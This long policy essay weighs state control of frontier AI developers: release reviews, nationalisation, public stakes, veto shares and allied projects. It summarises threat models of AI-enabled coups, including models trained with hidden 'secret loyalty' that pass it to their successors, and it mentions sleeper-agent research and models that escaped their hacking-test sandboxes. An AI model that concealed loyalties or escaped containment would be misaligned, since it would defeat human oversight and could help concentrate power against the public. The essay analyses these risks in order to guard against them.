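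A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases. The official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release a model, according to Reporter.gr's Greek report *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. And when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

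Companies that refuse the review therefore risk what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request, so neither conclusion depended on assuming that OpenAI feared punishment.

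The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it. Officials need to keep some of their hacking tests classified, since a published test would help attackers and could end up in a model's training data. But they could publish the threshold that triggers a review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption long stated the key lengths they covered, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

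On 4 October Trump put the government's AI work under a new Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In late October the force was still working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). By December it was setting deadlines under the White House accord, including the one for hiring outside auditors, so its work covers how companies control their models internally as well as releases.

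On 4 December Hashim and colleagues wrote in Transformer that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They made the point in passing and gave no evidence for it. The events of June and July support it for models with exceptional hacking ability, because a developer that released such a model without the government's agreement risked losing it overnight. Those events don't show that every frontier release needs approval. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had to ask for approval.

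Even a strict review of releases would not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in an internal test. Delaying a release may also widen the gap between what a company can use and what the public knows about, as one commentator quoted by thezvi warned.

### Old laws and uncertain judges

The government gained considerable influence over two frontier developers without owning a share in either or passing a new law. Its two strongest powers came from 2018 statutes that were not written with frontier models in mind, and Congress did not vote on either use. This weakens the argument that public control has to wait for new legislation. But the old laws were poorly suited to the purpose. Export controls cut off allies who wanted the models for cyberdefence, and the supply-chain law led a court to treat a company's ethical limits as a form of manipulation.

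No single body clearly had the job of deciding whether a model was safe. In June the NSA's director had authority over which models counted as covered, CAISI tested safeguards, and the export-control bureau could restrict access. According to Axios, the Treasury Secretary took Jassy's call. Amazon had run the most important test. The Pentagon also complained that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude were too strong, while Commerce acted because a restriction had proved too weak. Both complaints could be justified, since one concerned military users and the other the public, but a developer would struggle to infer a general standard from them.

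Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It had an obvious interest in saying so while its product was offline, but the case for such a process doesn't depend on whether Commerce was right about Fable. Published criteria and written reasons would have let outsiders check its decision.

All four cases come from one administration, and two of them centred on Anthropic. This makes it hard to separate a policy on dangerous models from officials' dislike of one company. GPT-5.6 is useful evidence because OpenAI had no comparable public quarrel with the government and still had to limit the model's release. But the government treated OpenAI much more gently, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

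These cases also don't show whether the interventions made the public safer. Nobody has established whether criminals would have used Fable to do serious damage during the 19 days. It also remains unclear what would happen if a developer openly refused to withdraw a model and took the government to court, or if the danger came from a model that its developer had never planned to release.

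## What could go wrong if governments take control?

The US government could go much further than it did in 2026 by taking over the frontier developers or combining their work in one state project. A government with that much control could abuse it. It could also manage the technology badly, lose ground to China or push China into a faster race. Some of these dangers would be just as great if a single private company led the field, so an assessment of state control should identify which ones it would add.

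### Ruling without helpers

Anyone who wants to seize a country illegally needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI far more capable than today's could remove this check. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) They describe three routes:

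- **Open loyalty:** a leader replaces soldiers or civil servants with AI systems trained to obey that leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** somebody who controls training gives a model the hidden aim of serving them. The model helps build its successors and passes the aim on, perhaps until one of them runs military equipment.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons against opponents who have nothing comparable.

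AI systems could become openly loyal to a head of state without anyone plotting it. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

An invented example shows how much human refusal protects a country. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If the officers are replaced with 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of refusing, and every copy makes the same choice, the order succeeds 99% of the time. Real officers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent and one in 23,000 is too low, but a wide gap would remain even after a large correction. If the developer has trained the model well, however,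 all 1,000 copies refuse, so a great deal depends on who controls the training.

Companies currently develop advanced AI, so their heads could also make it secretly loyal to themselves. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, especially once AI has replaced the engineers who might notice. A chief executive has no army, so he or she would have to spread the hidden loyalty through systems that other people buy, or have the company build weapons in secret. A head of state already has an army and emergency powers, but would have to get obedient systems adopted while courts, legislators and journalists are watching.

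Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it, although the deception in current models is basic and easy to find. The more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 show that a few battalions can be enough if other forces don't intervene. Exclusive access is the closest of the three routes to current practice, because developers already use their best models internally for months before release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted access to models that were unusually good at hacking. This protects the public from criminals, but it leaves the strongest tools with fewer people. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing dangerous models with more trusted outsiders, such as auditors and legislators from every major party, and monitoring their use.

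They also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose a conspirator has a 10% chance of secretly corrupting any one supplier's systems.

| What the conspirator needs | Army with one supplier | Army with three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Any one supplier's systems | 10% | 27% |
| Most suppliers' systems | 10% | 3% |
| Every supplier's systems | 10% | 0.1% |

*Chance of success*

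If one corrupted AI system is enough for a coup, an army that buys its systems from three suppliers makes a coup easier, because a conspirator has three chances to corrupt one. Using several suppliers helps prevent a coup only if the other systems would intervene, so the army would have to design them to check one another.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that companies' contracts should forbid uses that could support a coup, reasoning that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. This safeguard looks weaker after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude the company and look for a supplier with looser ones. If the government owned every developer, no independent supplier could refuse to allow such uses.

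### One project or several

A state takeover would not necessarily produce a single project, but national security officials might well prefer one. Forethought's rough research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with leaving several in place.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | No commercial rivals, though teams may still compete | Pressure to cut corners, which regulation could limit |
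| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead, but China may respond | Each project has fewer chips, and China has less reason to respond |
| Security of model weights | Fewer targets and more money, but heavier attacks | More targets, though the government could protect them all |
| Power | Little reason to share the best models, and few experts outside | Rivals sell access and can expose each other's abuses |

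The strongest argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing between domestic laboratories. But in Gan's model, a rule shared by all the laboratories removed most of the danger from racing without merging them. A merger would also end some benefits of competition, such as companies searching for faults in each other's models and publishing safety research to look more responsible.

Security is harder to judge. Suppose spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of five projects. The chance that they succeed at least once in a year is 41%, against 10% for a single project with the same defences. The single project would lose this advantage if it attracted heavier attacks that made theft about four times as likely. Forethought sees no reason why the US government could not protect several projects, but the companies' record on guarding weights and containing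 agents is poor. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. The government could give that help to five companies, but it would have to protect all five very well.

Forethought's deciding objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. A company with rivals has to sell its best models to survive, because customers would otherwise go elsewhere, so the rest of society gets nearly the same capabilities as the developer. A single project could be told to sell access and submit to checks, but its leaders could reverse those policies. It would also probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several projects would, because there is only one president.

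Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising is "probably net bad". This is partly because its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many in the field. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship in exchange for an end to the race. Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

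Rising costs won't necessarily leave only one project, so the argument over how many there should be may still matter, though some people think it is pointless. If sales come to more than twice the cost of developing a frontier model, two developers can split the market and both make money. At the end of 2026, at least five American companies were still competing.

### Would the state be any good at it?

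Even a well-intentioned government could run AI badly. In R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail. Under government control, he argues, officials would have to pick the winners, and companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. R Street is a free-market think tank, and Thierer objects to small government shareholdings as well as full ownership.

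The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more practical objection, summarised in TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). Top AI researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, governments have a poor record with advanced software, and their purchasing rules slow them down. Even in China, where the state is far more powerful, private companies built the strongest models.

These are four separate claims, and the evidence for them varies.

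Governments pay less than AI companies, and even the president of the United States earns only $400,000. But a state project could hire contractors at market rates, as the Manhattan Project did. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can attract good evaluators when it pays for them, but this is only weak evidence that a state project could attract the people who train frontier models.

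Cowen's claim about procurement fits the general reputation of government software, but the summary doesn't compare public and private AI projects, and there are hardly any to compare. A state that took over a working laboratory would inherit its staff, code and chips. Slow procurement would do harm later, if buying more chips took a year instead of a month.

**Political direction.** A government can direct a company while owning little of it, as examples in R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* show. When Airbus had to cut jobs after its A380 airliner fell two years behind schedule, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose them. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20%, and used the votes to defeat a resolution that the carmaker's board supported. The Trump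 administration has used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois.

It is less clear that the companies became worse at what they do. R Street admits that Airbus is a mixed case, but that understates its success, since Airbus became the equal of Boeing. R Street's third example is Deutsche Telekom, which stayed partly state-owned and protected its old copper network while Scandinavia moved ahead in broadband. But the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, so partial state ownership cannot explain why Germany fell behind. Weak competition is a better explanation, and a private monopoly would have had the same reasons to protect its copper.

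**Lost competition.** The AI industry offers some evidence that government control could reduce competition. Anthropic overtook OpenAI's sales within two years, which could not have happened if officials had chosen OpenAI as the national champion in 2023. Thierer's best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares and came to protect existing airlines from newcomers. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board, decided that the only solution was to abolish it. The airlines were private, though, so the example is stronger evidence against heavy regulation of entry and prices than against government ownership.

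*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, takes the opposite view. It proposes running the companies' research like the US national laboratories, under congressional supervision, and cites public successes in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. The telecommunications example is doubtful, since much of the pioneering work came from Bell Labs, part of a private monopoly. The condition in the title has also not been met, as Anthropic's stock-market debut showed. But the successes in space and nuclear power show that governments can do advanced research. It remains unclear whether they can do it quickly in a field where the products change every few months.

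Finally, Thierer worries that a government that controlled AI models could influence what people believe, since they increasingly rely on AI for facts and advice. He notes that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because of their reporting on the Iran war. This kind of abuse doesn't require superhuman AI or government ownership. The broadcasters were private companies that merely needed a licence, so the objection also applies to proposals to license AI models.

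### China as an argument for both sides

People who want state control often argue that only a government can keep China from getting the most powerful models. They say that companies leak, hire from all over the world and publish their results, while a state project could work in secret with military-grade security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how geopolitical rivalry pushes governments to centralise AI in the name of security. That rivalry also destroys the trust that two countries would need to verify each other's safeguards.

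Opponents of state control also appeal to China. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, says that private investors move fast while Washington works at the speed of "an entrenched committee", and warns that America "cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state". Its members would lose from state control, and its argument is more a slogan than evidence. Cowen's observation that private companies lead in China too supports the case better.

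The two sides are partly talking about different things, since secrecy protects a lead that a country already has, while speed creates one. A state project might keep secrets better but move more slowly, and its net effect on the American lead would depend on how China responded. Suppose that, with development left to companies, the United States would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and China in 30. Centralising saves the Americans six months by pooling chips but adds two months of bureaucratic delay, so they get there in 20. Their lead grows from six months to 10 if China doesn't centralise, but shrinks to four if China does and saves six months too.

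| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither centralises | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Only the United States does | 20 months | 30 months | 10 months |
| Both do | 20 months | 24 months | 4 months |

In the second row, America has time to pause for most of a year at the most dangerous point. In the third, it has less time to pause than if it had done nothing, and safety researchers everywhere have had four fewer months to work. With different numbers, America could end up better off, for example if China lacked the chips to speed up. Even then, a government that had centralised to beat China might find it politically impossible to pause.

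According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in mid-2026, each country takes the other's moves as proof of militarisation. Chinese analysts point to the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and to Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA on operations against Chinese networks. American analysts often assume that the Chinese state effectively owns China's private laboratories, although the essay found no evidence that they were deeply involved in military work. It expects Beijing to consider tighter control if American laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold first, and Washington to do the same after a Chinese breakthrough. Each government could therefore unintentionally prompt the other to tighten control.

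But the essay gives a reason to doubt that China would copy an American takeover outright. Beijing can already steer companies through its control of chips, data and procurement, and it worries that seizing the companies would drive away the researchers who make them useful. It might leave them private and respond to an American state project with more espionage and closer military ties.

*Against racing to AGI* lists among the assumptions behind the argument for racing that a country's security depends on who first gains a decisive advantage from AGI, and that some other country is already racing or soon will be. A state project can make the second assumption come true. Talks would be a less drastic way to test it, and The Cairo Review recommends a narrow agenda that includes incident reports and dangerous capabilities. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China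 for AI incidents on 25 September. This is a start, but neither side will learn from it what the other is building.

### Designing a central project to be safer

If a government did centralise, it could build in protections from the beginning. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes seven features for a project under direct US government control:

1. Engineers report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing and whenever a model shows a listed ability.
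2. The project halts when a model crosses a danger threshold fixed in advance.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approves or blocks major steps.
4. Internal auditors examine how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division follows rival countries and prepares for crises, including an attempted seizure of power from inside.
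6. A research group develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. A plan limits how much AI research the AI systems may do, with more supervision as they speed it up.

Any engineer could stop a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training, after its first stage, before internal use and before each new permission, the engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that carrying on was safe. Staff who disagreed with a decision could argue their case anonymously through a representative, an idea adapted from the US nuclear regulator.

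These rules are stricter than any the companies have adopted. A single project could apply them without worrying that a less careful American rival would overtake it, which Hastings-Woodhouse regards as a key advantage. Fear of China would remain, and she expects it to tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive. She also thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause.

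Most of the features protect better against accidents than against abuse. The emergency stop relies on many engineers watching, and a leader might replace them with AI. Davidson and colleagues would therefore keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. They would also record a digital fingerprint of each model in several places, so that nobody could alter the model unnoticed after training. They want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee the whole project, and would let several organisations sell access to its models.

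Forethought suggests a narrower project that could only carry out the first, most expensive stage of training and test the results for safety. Private companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would end the domestic race to train larger models and still give the public access. But Forethought asks what would stop a powerful project from ignoring its limits, and has seen no convincing answer. OpenAI's board had legal authority in 2023 but could not keep Altman out. An AI project that the army and the intelligence agencies depended on would be much harder to overrule than a company like OpenAI.

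### What state ownership adds

*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that power can concentrate in companies or in states, by different routes but with similar results for everyone else. Comparing a state project with a private company that has no serious rival separates the two kinds of danger.

| Danger | Private monopoly | Single state project |
|---|---|---|
| A few people have exclusive access to the best models | Yes | Yes |
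| Nobody outside has the skill to detect secret loyalties | Yes | Yes |
| Little pressure to improve or to share | Yes | Yes |
| The same people control the models and the army | Only if the army depends on the company | Yes |
| The owner is also the regulator | No | Yes |
| Government pay and purchasing rules slow the work | No | Yes, unless contractors do it |

The dangers in the first three rows come from concentration, and nationalising a monopoly would leave all of them in place. The most serious dangers it would add are in the next two rows. A government can investigate a private monopoly, fine it or break it up, and a company can take the government to court, as Anthropic did in 2026 with mixed success. If the state owned the only project, both would lose the strongest check on their power. Courts and legislators would remain, but most of the experts they needed to help judge the project's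 models would work for the project.

The risk of provoking China depends more on a company's military ties than on who owns it, so it does not belong in the table. Chinese analysts were already alarmed by a privately owned company whose engineers worked at the NSA.

A government that bought a small stake in each of several competing developers would create much less danger than one that merged them, even if it kept the merged company private. Rival developers could still expose an abuse, and a researcher who refused an order could work for one of them instead. Small stakes would still carry some risk, since France overruled Renault's board while owning less than a fifth of the company.

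## Would public ownership or a public project do better?

A government's strongest reason to own an AI company would be to make the decisions that no rule covers, such as how thoroughly to check a model when a deadline is close, or whether to hold back a model that worries the staff but breaks no law. These decisions fall to the owner because a regulator can only enforce existing rules. Owners also receive the profits, but a government that only wants money can raise taxes.

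### A lesson from prisons

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) works out when the decisions a contract leaves open justify public ownership. Its main example is a prison, which a government can run itself or hand to a private contractor. In either case a contract describes the basic service but can't specify everything that affects quality, so a contractor could hire cheaper guards without breaching it.

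In their model, the prison's manager can look for ways to cut costs, which usually lowers quality, and for ways to improve quality. Only the owner can approve a change. A private manager owns the prison, so they can cut costs freely and keep all the savings. To profit from an improvement, they have to ask the government for more money, and the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and may receive less than half of the gain because the government can replace them and still use part of their idea.

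In an invented example, finding a way to manage a prison with fewer guards takes $8 million worth of effort and saves $20 million, but makes the prison less safe. Finding a better security system takes $4 million worth of effort and is worth $10 million to the public. The private manager pursues both ideas. A public manager who is easy to replace, and so gets only a quarter of any net gain, pursues neither. One who is hard to replace gets half, which makes the security system worth pursuing.

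| Harm from having fewer guards | Private manager | Public manager, easy to replace | Public manager, hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | +$12 million | 0 | +$6 million |
| $15 million | +$3 million | 0 | +$6 million |
| $19 million | −$1 million | 0 | +$6 million |

*Net benefit to society*

In the model, private ownership always costs less, but quality can be better or worse. Public ownership is clearly better when cost-cutting does a lot of hidden damage and either improvements matter little or public employees have good reason to make them.

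### How far AI fits the model

Hart and colleagues don't discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an inference. But their central assumption, that contracts are incomplete, fits AI well. They point out that any regulation can be seen as an incomplete contract, and AI regulation is very incomplete. For example, the developers had decided for themselves how to isolate the hacking tests that models escaped from in 2026.

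The model also assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. In AI, skipping a $10 million test could cause billions of dollars of damage, which makes the case for public ownership stronger than in the model. Competition weakens the case. The government is the prison's only customer, while AI companies sell to millions, and Hart and colleagues show that competing private suppliers have the right incentives if customers can judge quality. AI customers can judge whether a model writes good code much better than whether it endangers outsiders, so competition improves usefulness more than safety.

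Innovation is always good in the model, but a more capable AI system can be more dangerous. If developers are moving too fast, a public laboratory's weaker incentives to innovate might be an advantage, though they would also slow safety research.

The basic model assumes that the government is honest and understands what the manager is doing. When Hart and colleagues drop the assumption of honesty, a corrupt politician privatises too much, because a private buyer will pay a larger bribe, while a politician who rewards supporters with jobs keeps too much in public hands. For AI, the assumption that the government understands the manager's work may be the bigger problem, since officials can refuse a dangerous shortcut only if they recognise it.

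On this reasoning, a government should first take over the work where shortcuts are most dangerous and innovation is least valuable, such as guarding model weights or running hazardous tests. Product development is the worst candidate for public ownership. Ownership can be divided this way because, as Hart and colleagues note, the right to use a facility may matter more than who owns the building.

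### Steering companies that stay private

A government can gain some of an owner's power over a company without buying it. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) writes that nationalisation starts with subsidies, export controls, government contracts and control over chips, and "rarely begins with a flag being planted on private property". He thinks that, in this sense, it has already begun.

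Soft nationalisation is the gradual growth of state control over companies that remain private. Each new security worry leads officials to use another power. They might vet a laboratory's staff, restrict its customers, impose military-grade security or put an official in its management. Supporters argue that the US government mainly wants control over uses that affect national security, which it can get without spending trillions of dollars or running a chatbot business.

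The main objection to soft nationalisation is that nobody ever votes on all the steps together. Each step can look modest, as the government's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, while the companies and the public lose track of who is responsible for what. Congress could meet this objection by defining and limiting the government's powers in law. Whether soft nationalisation would last is less clear, because a government that believed superintelligence was close would probably find a way around the legal and financial obstacles to taking full control.

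China has gone further with this approach. The Cairo Review described the state's control over chips, data and contracts. Since 2023, the state has also required its mostly private developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Sometimes it takes a tiny stake in a company. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

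So a state can make the final decision on a release while owning almost nothing. But China's method relies on companies having little hope of defeating the government in court, and officials use the same powers for censorship. American companies can sue and win, as Anthropic did in one of its two cases against the Pentagon. A democracy that copied China's method would have to weaken companies' ability to challenge the government in court or accept less control.

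### Shares for the public

American officials have considered something closer to ownership. Sam Altman first suggested to President Trump in 2025 that AI companies could give the government shares, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). In June 2026 Trump said that "pieces" of the companies might go to the American public and that his team would look into it. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman was proposing a 5% stake from each leading company. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration. When *TIME* later asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (CoinGape).

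Trump's model is the government's stake in the chip maker Intel. The government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion in 2025 without taking a board seat. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion by October 2026. It counts 43 such deals since Trump returned to office, many with structures whose legal basis no court has tested.

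A 5% stake would pay each American little. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and OpenAI the $1.4 trillion it has been seeking, 5% of both would be worth $170 billion, or about $500 per American, and a 4% return would pay each person $20 a year. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the major AI companies through a $7 trillion fund that would pay everyone $1,000 a year, according to HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*. Those payments would total about $340 billion a year, so the fund would have to earn nearly 5% annually and would depend on AI companies keeping their valuations. Unlike Altman, Sanders would also use the shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

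The main objection to public stakes is that they give the regulator a reason to be lenient. Suppose a safety delay would reduce Anthropic's value by 10%, or $200 billion. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $10 billion, and one with half would lose $100 billion. Kalash wants an independent fund to hold the shares, with no power over what models say and few or no votes. Companies would get no exemption from safety, liability or competition law, and no promise of a rescue. These conditions would reduce the conflict of interest, but a shareholder with no votes cannot stop a release, so a passive stake shares money but makes AI safer only indirectly.

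In October, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to an in-house public benefit fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that the companies have not decided who will choose the beneficiaries. With a government fund, voters would have at least some influence over that choice.

A veto share, often called a golden share, gives the government control but little money, the reverse of a passive stake. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals for shares that would let governments veto decisions when public safety is threatened. In the prison example, a private manager who needed permission only for cost cuts would still develop the better security system, but would drop the plan for fewer guards unless it did little harm. If AI companies behaved similarly, a veto share would preserve much of their reason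 to innovate.

But officials might use the veto for other purposes, as the administration did at U.S. Steel. A veto share is also a private bargain, so terms could differ between companies, whereas a licensing law applies to all of them. The government could reduce both problems by limiting the veto to listed decisions, such as releasing a model or publishing its weights, and explaining each veto in writing.

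### Taking over the companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that start-ups can't keep the secrets of superintelligence from China, and that Washington will end up running a project to build it in secure facilities. The project might legally be a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, much as private contractors build military aircraft. The state would then direct the work without owning all of it.

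Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a fully state-run project very unlikely. The US government has done little large-scale nationalisation for decades, and the companies would resist. Much of the American stock market's value depends on AI profits, so cutting investors out could cause a crash. Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that these are peacetime obstacles, which a government might ignore if it thought it was about to lose a war. That is plausible, but the government would then be building the project in a hurry and probably in secret, when its safeguards would be weakest.

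In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that the public should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He added the point about payment after readers mistook an earlier column for a call to bail the companies out. He sees seizure as a question of sovereignty because, he argues, a few owners control a weapon of mass destruction. He proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies over.

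The Act is a poor fit because, as Belfield explains, it mostly makes companies fill government orders before any others. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require fair payment for the property. At the valuations above, Anthropic and OpenAI would together cost $3.4 trillion, well over half of what the federal government collects in a year. Ackerman could argue that compensation should not reward owners for endangering the public, but a court would be unlikely to reduce the price to nothing.

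Schneier and Sanders would avoid that price by waiting for the companies to fail. They argue on Schneier on Security that this could happen because models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, while competitors give away open-weight models that are nearly as good. The government would then turn each company's research operation into a national laboratory. Local or regional utilities would own the computing and charge regulated prices, as many do for water.

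Schneier and Sanders would pay the researchers like civil servants and let anyone who objected leave. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because Google and Meta would presumably still be hiring. If a national laboratory lost its best people to them, it would own the name and the old models while more advanced ones were built elsewhere. But a crash severe enough to ruin OpenAI and Anthropic would probably reduce pay and hiring everywhere.

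The government would also have to be careful about what it bought. If it took over all of Anthropic, it would inherit the computing contracts the company cannot cancel. Buying only the models and equipment out of bankruptcy could leave suppliers with most of that cost. Kalash warns against the opposite outcome, in which investors keep the profits from the good years and taxpayers take over the losses.

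### A public option

Instead of taking over existing developers, a government could fund an alternative. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that publishing a model's weights does little for most people, who lack the chips and expertise to use them. They want public money to pay for running and improving models as well as training them, and they want universities, national laboratories or other accountable bodies to host the models for everyone.

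Some AI development is already public. Volunteers and researchers trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and Schneier on Security lists public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. But these projects are far from the frontier. Tan and colleagues report that European countries divided their limited computing power among models for different languages, so no project had enough to build a frontier model. Competing at the frontier would be expensive even for the US government. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone will cost about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is available, nearly a fifth of the $200 billion that Congress spends annually on research and development.

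A public model can be useful without being the best in the world. A school or small business could use one that was a year behind, and a public laboratory would train experts who could later inspect private models. The more serious limitation is that a public project can't stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous model. It could also add to the danger if it published the weights of a powerful model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones.

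### Projects that countries share

Belfield would rather the United States built frontier AI together with its allies and its companies. The partners would pool money, chips, energy and staff in one project, which would start as a pilot and gradually absorb private efforts. Allies have something to offer, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-making machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the best chips. They could also threaten to build their own project if the United States left them out, though Belfield doubts they would follow through.

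He ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project looks much better than the others until the last row of the table. Belfield's rankings are his own judgments, and they depend on how the project would make decisions. He expects Washington to consult the allies and then decide for itself, which would keep the project fast but give the allies little control. Their main protection would be the threat to withdraw, which would give them some leverage at the start, when Washington needs their money, but much less once the system exists.

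Belfield also argued that the largest computing clusters might become too expensive for companies, so governments would have to help pay. That argument has weakened since 2024. The big technology companies' spending plans for 2026 suggest that they can pay for the clusters without government help, though governments may still want control.

Some proposals would give more countries a say in how AI is developed. CERN, the European physics laboratory, publishes its results and is governed by a council in which each member state has one vote. A "CERN for AI" could build models for all its members, and according to Belfield, the European Commission was reportedly considering spending up to €100 billion on AI research inspired by CERN. But a body that published everything would also make its most dangerous discoveries available to criminals. The CERN model might be better suited to safety research,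 which most countries would benefit from sharing.

A body modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, would give members votes in proportion to their investment. That would be easier for the United States to accept because it could start with the most votes, but countries that could invest only a little would have little influence.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that powerful governments would agree to the most inclusive arrangements, or that an international organisation could keep up with private developers. He proposes using the stock market instead. Anyone could buy shares in the company or companies building AGI, including foreign governments, perhaps up to 20% for each country. Rivals such as China could then profit from an American success, which might make them less eager to race. The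 host government would still regulate the company and could block a release, but it would promise not to seize it. The company would put some of its data centres in other countries to make that promise credible.

Rich people own most shares, but Bostrom argues that a purely American project would be even less equal. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share of a nationalised project and foreigners had none, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96, because so few of the world's people are American. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and he counts shares as if they always brought influence.

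Anthropic's stock-market listing shows why public ownership or a public project may not do better. People in many countries can now own part of Anthropic, much as Bostrom proposed, but the founders' special share outvotes them on most matters. Wide ownership also gives pension funds and foreign governments a reason to oppose a costly shutdown. Investors most need the government's promise not to seize the company when a worried government might most want to break it.

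### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who owns the developer | Who can stop a release | Who gains financially | Rough earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalisation | Private investors | Company, or officials using existing powers | Investors | Under way |
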